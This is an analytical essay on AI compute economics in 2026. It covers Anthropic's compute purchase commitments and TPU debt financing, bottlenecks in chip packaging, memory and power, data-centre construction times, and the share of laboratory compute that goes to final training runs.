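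*Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." Rao considered buying too little just as fatal, because a laboratory without enough compute can't serve its customers and falls behind the frontier. He spends 30 to 40 per cent of his time on compute decisions.

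The decision is hard because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Rao said that very small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes over such periods. For example, demand rises 12.4-fold in 18 months if it grows 15 per cent a month, but only 5.6-fold if it grows 10 per cent a month. A laboratory that orders for the faster rate and gets the slower one has no customers for more than half of its capacity. If it makes the opposite mistake, it turns away more than half of its demand.

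Anthropic's customers carry little of this risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contractually promised Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, while its own minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion, nearly 25 times as much.

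The commitments have since grown. News reports put the total at between about $540 billion and about $800 billion, and the figures differ mainly because some leave out the chip leases. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue needs to grow by about half just to match that cost. That would take a little over three months at the third quarter's growth rate, or more than a year at 10 per cent a quarter.

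Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and that he would rather lose some customers in the short term. Hyperscalers can take more risk because they have other businesses and can use spare servers elsewhere. When investors asked about overbuilding in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have options (Day, 2025, *AI spending spree tests investors' patience at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet*).

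Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while contract rents for the H100 were rising. Falling chip prices therefore can't explain the increase, but fast-growing revenue and the fear of running short of compute can. Expected hardware progress may still have played a part, because some of the money will go to newer chips that do more work per dollar.

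### Renting out Colossus 1

A company that has built too much can rent the excess to a competitor. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, later acquired xAI. In May 2026 SpaceX revealed that Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole site, which has about 220,000 GPUs and uses about 300 megawatts. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to AESOP Academy (2026).

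Anthropic valued the capacity highly. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to a summary of Epoch AI's research by ClawdBytes (2026). If the rent covered only that site, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than twice the price of a one-year H100 contract in April. But ClawdBytes reports that the deal also includes part of a second site, Colossus 2, so the true price is lower.

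By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had extended the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX expects to deliver the full capacity in December 2026. Once it does, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, almost as much as its total compute spending at the third quarter's annual rate.

The deal suggests that overbuilding is less dangerous for a single company than Rao's warning implies, provided that another company is short of chips. If every laboratory overbuilt at once, nobody would rent the excess. SpaceX still carries much of the risk, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, by contrast, require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

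### How Anthropic borrowed for a gigawatt of TPUs

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Campbell Hutcheson, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the resulting projects. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for data centres to house such equipment.

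A special-purpose company that exists only for this transaction, rather than Anthropic itself, borrowed the $34.5 billion. Investors lent against Anthropic's promise to lease the TPU systems for five years. The company buys the racks of TPUs, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

One company holds the lease, the racks and the debt, so lenders can judge this deal without assessing the rest of Anthropic's or Broadcom's business. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, owns the company and put in $800 million, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. That is about 2 per cent of the money, and the rest is debt.

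The debt has three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the racks are sold, senior lenders must get all their money back before junior lenders get any. Banks bought the A1 notes, while insurers and similar institutions bought the A2 notes. B investors also paid only 98 to 99 cents per dollar of debt, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

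Broadcom, which develops and supplies the TPUs with Google, provides the backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays the senior lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic defaults when the company still owes $20 billion of senior debt and $3 billion of junior debt. If the racks sell for $12 billion, the senior lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion, and the junior lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $22 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the junior lenders recover $2 billion.

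The backstop made most of the loan cheaper. The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points lower than the B rate, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Hutcheson treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first. It isn't clear, though, that investors would have lent the whole $34.5 billion at 8.5 per cent without Broadcom.

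Lenders also release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it. Around $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027.

The data centres are financed in the same way, but through different companies. At each of five sites, a project company borrows from investors, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Fluidstack's rent repays the loans. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

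The five sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At the Lake Mariner site, Fluidstack's initial lease runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs. The developer, TeraWulf, has promised to fund any work needed to complete the buildings. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The $3.2 billion of debt still carries 7.75 per cent interest, a rate Hutcheson attributes to possible construction delays and the limits of Google's backstop.

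The loans come to roughly $35 billion per gigawatt for TPUs and $11 billion per gigawatt for data centres. The total of about $45 billion is between Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre and Jensen Huang's upper figure of $50 billion.

### The dispute over finance

Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when it was much smaller, and he expects larger deals as revenue grows. An article in The Information has the opposite conclusion in its headline, "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck". The article, which the site labels "Partner Content", reports on a panel with executives from the AI cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda.

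The executives' remarks were more qualified than the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets would always finance capacity for customers with investment-grade credit, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said the problem could be "choreography" rather than capital, because data centres take years to build and demand arrives much faster. Their comments suggest that money is available for projects with a reliable customer. Anthropic's bonds, however, are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

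Anthropic's TPU loan fits this reading. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, before Anthropic had opened its accounts to them. But this was only 13 per cent of the debt. Apollo announced that Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier laboratories through 2028. If every gigawatt cost as much as the first, this would require about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it to offer lenders the same protection.

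Broadcom's exposure would be smaller in practice because laboratories will have repaid some of the early loans before the last ones begin. The more serious weakness is that Broadcom would have to pay when demand for AI had collapsed, just as its own chip sales fell. Supplier credit can therefore cover a financing gap more safely for one deal than for twenty. Hutcheson's case study is good evidence that financing did not stop Anthropic's first gigawatt, but weaker evidence that it would not stop the twentieth.

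Weaker borrowers already face harsher terms. Oracle's capex was 174 per cent of its operating cash flow in the financial year to May 2026, and its shares had fallen 36 per cent that year by late July. Microsoft still pays for its capex from its cash flow. Nebius, which is much smaller than either, could raise money for one project because Meta had promised to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius didn't sell.

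Technology shares fell in October 2026, after investors had begun to doubt that data centres would earn enough to justify the debt behind them. Borrowing had also become more expensive. Alphabet's shares dropped 12.6 per cent after its results, so it would have to issue about 14 per cent more shares to raise the same amount. By 19 November the Nasdaq index had lost more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

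Capital had become more expensive, but large deals continued. SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Prospective investors cut their valuations of Anthropic from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November, yet the company sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78.

Capital may have become scarcer for the companies that build data centres than for laboratories. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter was an early investor in Anthropic, said the firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure companies, while he praised the IPO as a way to invest in AI applications. One investor is weak evidence, but if many others did the same, laboratories would have plenty of money while the builders struggled to raise it.

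Anthropic's cash reserves are the best evidence that money was not its immediate limit. At the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly 15 times what it had spent on compute in the previous six months. Yet it reported in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute". A company in that position can't buy chips quickly enough, although it may also keep a large reserve to reassure suppliers that it can honour its contracts.

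The shortage may still have begun with a lack of money. Most of the capacity that Anthropic used in early 2026 came from orders it had placed 12 to 18 months before, around the time of its $3.5 billion round. Its annualized revenue was then only about $1 billion, so it could not have safely committed to much more. Given the same lag, if the fall in October made laboratories and lenders more cautious, it would affect available compute only from late 2027.

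## Chip production, electricity and construction time as limits

Even with its large cash reserve, Anthropic could not buy compute that nobody had built yet. To make accelerators, TSMC produces dozens of processor dies on each silicon wafer, then joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, using a packaging process called CoWoS. The finished modules go into servers and racks.

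### The delay at each step

The lags for dies, memory and packaging below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The fit-out time is a default value in Epoch AI's study of construction speeds, and the time for a whole campus comes from Epoch AI's dashboard. The figure for servers is much less reliable because it is a guess by the blogger Alderson in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*.

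| Step | Typical time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die leaves the wafer factory | 10 weeks before the accelerator's sale | 8–14 weeks |
| HBM goes into the package | 8 weeks before the sale | 8–16 weeks |
| Packaging begins | 8 weeks before the sale | 6–10 weeks |
| Finished chip starts work in a server | at least 1 month later | |
| Building opens after its roof is complete | 150 days | |
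| Campus reaches one gigawatt | 2.1 years after construction starts | |

The rows overlap, so their times can't be added together. Memory and packaging share the same eight weeks because the memory must be available when packaging begins. The ten weeks for a die start when its wafer is finished, so they don't include the time TSMC needs to make the wafer.

Alderson's estimate of a month assumes ideal conditions. He also mentions widespread reports that overheating and leaks delayed Nvidia's GB200, which needs liquid cooling, though he describes much of this as rumour.

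The wait for a grid connection has no typical length because it depends on the local utility's spare capacity. If a building still lacks power or cooling 150 days after its roof is complete, Epoch AI pushes back its estimated opening date until there is evidence of both.

Building a data center campus takes far longer than making a chip, so in a normal market a company could start construction first and order most of its chips a year later. When the chip factories are full, it also has to reserve their output in advance.

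### Why packaging and memory limited output in 2025

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and of its HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor dies. It concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks.

The four companies used 12 per cent of advanced wafers. To double their output, they would have had to take another 12 per cent from the makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment, or about one in seven of the wafers those makers used. That would have been expensive but possible. But the four companies already used 90 per cent of packaging, so taking the rest from other customers would have raised their output by only a ninth, and any further increase had to wait for new packaging lines.

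To estimate supply, the researchers used a different method for each component:

- **Wafers:** They divided TSMC's revenue from its advanced processes by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- **Packaging:** TSMC does not publish its capacity, so they drew straight lines between analysts' year-end estimates. This gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
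- **HBM:** They started from Micron's estimates of the size of the market and arrived at $31.6 billion.

The demand estimate adds Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to the number of each chip sold, then multiplies by the silicon, memory and packaging that each chip needs. The calculation was repeated many times, with a value for each uncertain input drawn at random from a range.

The wafer estimates agree fairly well with independent ones. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. The number of chips sold is less certain, because companies report revenue by division rather than by chip.

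The evidence of scarcity is stronger for packaging than for memory. The figure for packaging supply is an estimate of capacity, so a share close to 100 per cent means the lines were nearly full. The figure for HBM supply is an estimate of sales. Since almost all HBM goes into AI chips, the four designers would account for most sales even if the memory makers had idle factories. Showing that memory was scarce therefore also requires evidence from the memory makers.

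The bottleneck shifted away from TSMC's CoWoS packaging during the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to between 80 and 85 per cent after TSMC expanded capacity.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. Chinese companies had bought large amounts of it in 2024, including an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December alone, before new American export controls cut off those sales. Demand from American chip designers more than replaced the lost Chinese demand, partly because their new chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025, the four companies bought nearly all the HBM available.

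Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

### Memory, packaging and wafers in late 2026

By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. In its October results, SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. It blamed the difficulty of the newest manufacturing processes and the time needed to build factories.

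SK hynix told investors that its ordinary memory and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim depends on negotiations that SK hynix considers very likely to succeed.

A memory maker benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, so its forecasts deserve some caution. Customers' behavior is better evidence. They were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could supply, as 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, and some planned to use shorter stacks, which they would be unlikely to do if memory were easy to get. With dies of the same density, going from twelve layers to eight would cut an accelerator's memory from 288 gigabytes to 192, but the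 same number of dies would supply 50% more accelerators. SK hynix expects denser dies to make up for much of the lost capacity.

SK hynix has the money to expand. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating profit was 80 per cent of revenue, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for the year. It also intends to invest considerably more in 2027. But 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, report that it will build the shells of its new factories early and open their clean rooms in stages, adding equipment as demand requires. One of its plants, M15X in Cheongju, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The shortage therefore results partly from construction time and partly from a memory maker's fear of having too many factories when demand falls.

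Packaging capacity is still growing, though more slowly. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates that put capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoints of these ranges imply growth of 2.6-fold in 2024, 1.9-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026.

Processor dies could become the next bottleneck, because Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process while Blackwell uses an older one. The four designers needed roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If all had been 3-nanometre wafers, they would have been nearly 30 per cent of the world's output of about 1.4 million. Phone and PC makers want the same wafers, so outbidding them becomes more expensive as the AI share grows. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

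### How fast the supply of compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Production started from a low base in 2023. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of that year and 422,000 in the last, according to Epoch AI's sales data.

An older figure of 3.3× a year instead measures growth since 2022 in the total computing power of all existing AI chips, including the surge of 2023.

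Growth may have slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin but had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Later figures support the lull explanation. Epoch AI reported in November that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. Nvidia's next quarterly results included $20 billion of revenue from Vera Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. Growth like this is expected from a new generation of chips, though one strong quarter can't settle the question.

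The packaging estimates suggest that growth of 2.5× is still physically possible. Average capacity in 2026 should be about 58 per cent higher than in 2025, so reaching 2.5× would also require about 58 per cent more computing power per packaged wafer. Rubin is 60 per cent faster than the GB300 in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be enough if the two packages are about the same size and Rubin makes up most of production, which it did not for much of 2026.

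Computing power has grown 2.5× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, which implies that spending on chips grew about 1.7× a year. This agrees with the 70 per cent annual growth in hyperscalers' capex, although the periods differ slightly. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 57 per cent of the growth in compute sold and better hardware for 43 per cent. Hardware's share is about twice its share for frontier training runs.

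A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply because the laboratory can take a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's at least in 2025. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year and the supply of new compute grows 2.5×, the run's share of that supply doubles every year, from 1 per cent today, for example, to 8 per cent in three years.

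### Two years to build a gigawatt

A one-gigawatt data centre can draw as much electricity as about a million American homes. Epoch AI measures how long such a site takes to build by using satellite images, permits and company statements to date when land clearing starts, when the site first operates and when its total capacity reaches a gigawatt. The images are not always frequent or sharp enough to give exact dates. When Epoch AI (2025) first reported that gigawatt sites could take two years or less to build, none had yet reached that size, so the result depended on projections.

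Those projections have held up reasonably well. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale sites to open that year. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed an estimated 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment at the New Carlisle site Amazon runs for Anthropic, 946 at SpaceX's Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40 per cent, which takes all three past a gigawatt. The estimates could be off by more than those margins, since only about 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

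The fastest schedule, which planned for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, looks too optimistic. Epoch AI's records for the site begin in February 2025, with no computing power installed, and show 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. That is 37 per cent of the November figure, which suggests a total capacity of around half a gigawatt after about 13 months.

The site with the most computing power has changed hands several times:

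| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

Since August 2024, the record for computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3× a year). The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power per watt at the largest sites therefore rose by about 43 per cent a year. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, although New Carlisle has more electrical capacity, presumably because Amazon's Trainium chips do less work per watt.

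Current plans imply slower growth, at 2.2× a year from Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028. A company could still announce a larger site, but if it takes two years to build, it won't open before Hyperion. Expanding an existing campus could be quicker.

The largest sites are no longer growing fast enough to sustain 5× annual growth in training compute by themselves. A run that used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at 40 per cent utilization would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4 and slightly more than the 4 × 10²⁷ that 5× annual growth from Grok 4 would require by November 2026. Hyperion could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, less than half of the 2.8 × 10²⁸ that the same trend would require by January 2028. A laboratory could close that gap with a seven-month run or by connecting several sites.

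Most of the compute from money committed to a new campus in late 2026 will arrive in late 2028. Some will arrive earlier, because companies open large sites building by building. Abilene, for example, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026. A laboratory can also get compute sooner by renting an existing site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but that moves compute between companies without adding to the total.

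Because of this delay, present capacity reflects budgets from about two years ago. If commitments grow 70 per cent a year, companies are now committing almost three times as much as when they planned the sites opening today. A sudden doubling of budgets would add little compute in 2027, and a sudden cut would also take time to have an effect, because a half-finished campus is usually worth completing.

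### Will power or chips run out first?

Some trade publications call electricity the binding constraint on AI. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centres, it more cautiously called power "a key constraint". Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects memory and chipmaking to limit AI before electricity does.

Companies have planned more data centres than they will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts will be built and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so that only 25 per cent of the planned power will be used. That 25 per cent seems too low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but stay below their planned size. A high failure rate also doesn't prove that a lack of electricity is the cause, since developers may propose more sites than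 they need, or fail to find a tenant or a lender.

By contrast, a forecast that SK hynix's finance chief gave investors suggests that cloud companies are securing power faster than they can install chips to use it. He expects their capital spending to grow by more than 60 per cent in 2027 and their secured power capacity to grow by more than 100 per cent. If compute sold grows 2.5× and computing power per watt improves by 43 per cent, the new chips will need only about 1.75 times as much power as those of the year before. But power under contract may not yet be connected, and SK hynix sells memory, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast.

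If power were a tighter limit than memory, finished accelerators would pile up in warehouses and chip designers would order less memory. If memory were the tighter limit, its price would rise sharply, designers would put less of it on each chip, and some powered buildings would wait for equipment. Rising GPU rents fit either case, since a running GPU already has both memory and electricity. The sharp rise in memory prices and the shorter HBM stacks of 2026 fit only a memory shortage, so the evidence for now favors Patel's view.

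Companies also have more ways around a shortage of electricity than a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They can run gas turbines on site while they wait for a grid connection, or build where power is available, as OpenAI and its partner G42 are doing in the United Arab Emirates. Moving to another country doesn't relieve a shortage of HBM, because every buyer depends on the same three suppliers. Even when memory limits the industry as a whole, power can still be the binding constraint for a company whose campus doesn't have enough of it.

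Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 named both chip production and power as possible obstacles. Chip production did become an obstacle within a year, held back first by packaging and then by memory. Companies have so far overcome power limits by spending more, and the electrical capacity of the largest site has more than doubled each year. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts for computing equipment by the second quarter of 2028. That would be growth of about 1.7× a year from New Carlisle's present capacity, well below the 2.3× of recent years.

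## How much of a laboratory's compute goes into one training run

A laboratory must still decide how many of its installed and powered chips to use for its next model. Available estimates suggest that the final training runs of released models use only a small part of a laboratory's compute. The largest run can therefore grow or shrink without a matching change in the laboratory's total compute budget.

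### Other uses for the same chips

Researchers use many of the remaining chips for experiments. They train small models to compare designs or mixtures of training data, then test the promising ones at larger scales, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Laboratories never release some of these models. They also use existing models to generate synthetic data for training later ones.

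Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. When this training produces a released model, it counts as part of the final run. It uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model generates its attempts one token at a time.

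Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, to explain why serving one user at a time is inefficient. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips have to read them from memory for every new token. This takes a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs almost 0.9 milliseconds at full memory speed, far longer than the arithmetic for a single user. The rack can generate a token for many users after each reading, so they share the reading time. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, adding users raises the rack's total output until about 870 share it.

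Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute and does not disclose how it divides the pool. Tom's Hardware estimated the division from the company's accounts, in billions of dollars:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
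| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |

The first row is the reported cost of revenue, which may include expenses other than compute. Serving paying customers therefore took at most 27 per cent of the total in 2026, compared with at most 44 per cent a year earlier.

The third row includes the compute that Anthropic's staff use to run Claude. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's busiest internal platform, according to Globaia, a website that compiles data on AI. Globaia also reports that safety work received 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development (R&D) compute in one week of July. That share is a low estimate, because when work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work.

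### What share final runs receive

Two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs and adds an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

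| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Each share covers all the final runs in the period, so the largest single run received a smaller share. For the Chinese companies, the researchers matched spending with models released about three months later, because a laboratory pays for training before it releases the model.

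Denain and Wu converted the training compute of most models into dollars with Epoch AI's usual formula. It calculates GPU-hours from peak speed and utilization, then multiplies them by a rental price. They assumed that the companies trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For pretraining, they used a utilization of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of inputs to see how much the results varied. Each draw applied one utilization and one price to every model, so an error in either doesn't average out across a company's models.

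Reinforcement learning is the weakest part of the calculation. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the appendix range is about a third of the midpoint of the main-text range, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix figures.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute is unknown. The researchers estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. This is a lower bound, because the company's total R&D spending still includes its research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably overestimated, because its disclosed spending covers compute from outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns. Its true share for final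 runs may be below 12 per cent.

The OpenAI estimate includes GPT-4.5, whose cost is uncertain by about a factor of two. Even if the cost of all OpenAI's final runs were wrong by that much, they would still account for only 5 or 19 per cent of R&D spending.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of operations, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs took 10 per cent of the spending and ran at 40 per cent utilization, while everything else ran at 20 per cent, final runs would perform about 18 per cent of the operations.

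If Anthropic's final runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of its R&D compute, they would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or 7 to 15 per cent of all its compute spending. These estimates are rough because the 10 and 23 per cent figures come from other companies in earlier years. Heavy internal use of Claude would make the final runs' share smaller.

A laboratory that uses 10 per cent of its R&D compute for final training runs could increase the compute for those runs fivefold a year for about 17 months without new hardware, by gradually raising their share to 100 per cent. But it would have to stop its experiments, and it would then be training a very large model with methods it had not tested.

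Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially when one video model can halve MiniMax's figure.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, was then improving models more per dollar than further pretraining. OpenAI also had little time to scale up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 while competitors were releasing new models. It therefore put more post-training into a smaller model.

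With a quarter of the parameters, a model can generate four times as many reinforcement learning attempts for the same compute. Researchers also get results sooner and can correct more mistakes before the release date. The smaller model costs less to serve, too.

Market conditions at the time support this explanation over a chip shortage. Rental prices for H100s on one-year contracts were falling for most of 2025, cloud companies had idle GPUs, and OpenAI's total computing power was growing around fourfold a year. These conditions don't rule out a shortage of very large clusters, which are harder to find than individual chips. But if a laboratory's largest run shrinks while its total compute keeps growing, the smaller run is weak evidence that the laboratory lacks money or chips.

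Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute again. No public estimate of GPT-6's training compute exists to check this against.

### Customers take chips and pay for more

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that customer demand for tokens grows about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4×.

The supply estimate starts from the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The researchers calculated how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, then adjusted the result to match 111 real tests of its predecessor, which has the same basic design. If every chip served that model, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long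 programming sessions.

The 10× figure for demand comes from two counts of tokens processed, Google's own and an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI calculated that the world's software engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if all those who work with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The higher figure is well within capacity for short requests but eight times the capacity for the longest ones.

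At these growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9× a year, so demand starting at 4 billion tokens a second would exceed the capacity for short requests in about 18 months. But the two rates aren't quite comparable, because the supply rate assumes a fixed model, while the token counts combine small and large models over a period when prices changed. Some of the growth in tokens probably came from cheaper and smaller models, which use less computing power per token. Demand for a fixed model at a fixed price could therefore be growing considerably more slowly than 10× a year.

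The supply rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running agents grew faster, at 4.6-fold in a year, but that is still less than half the growth rate of tokens.

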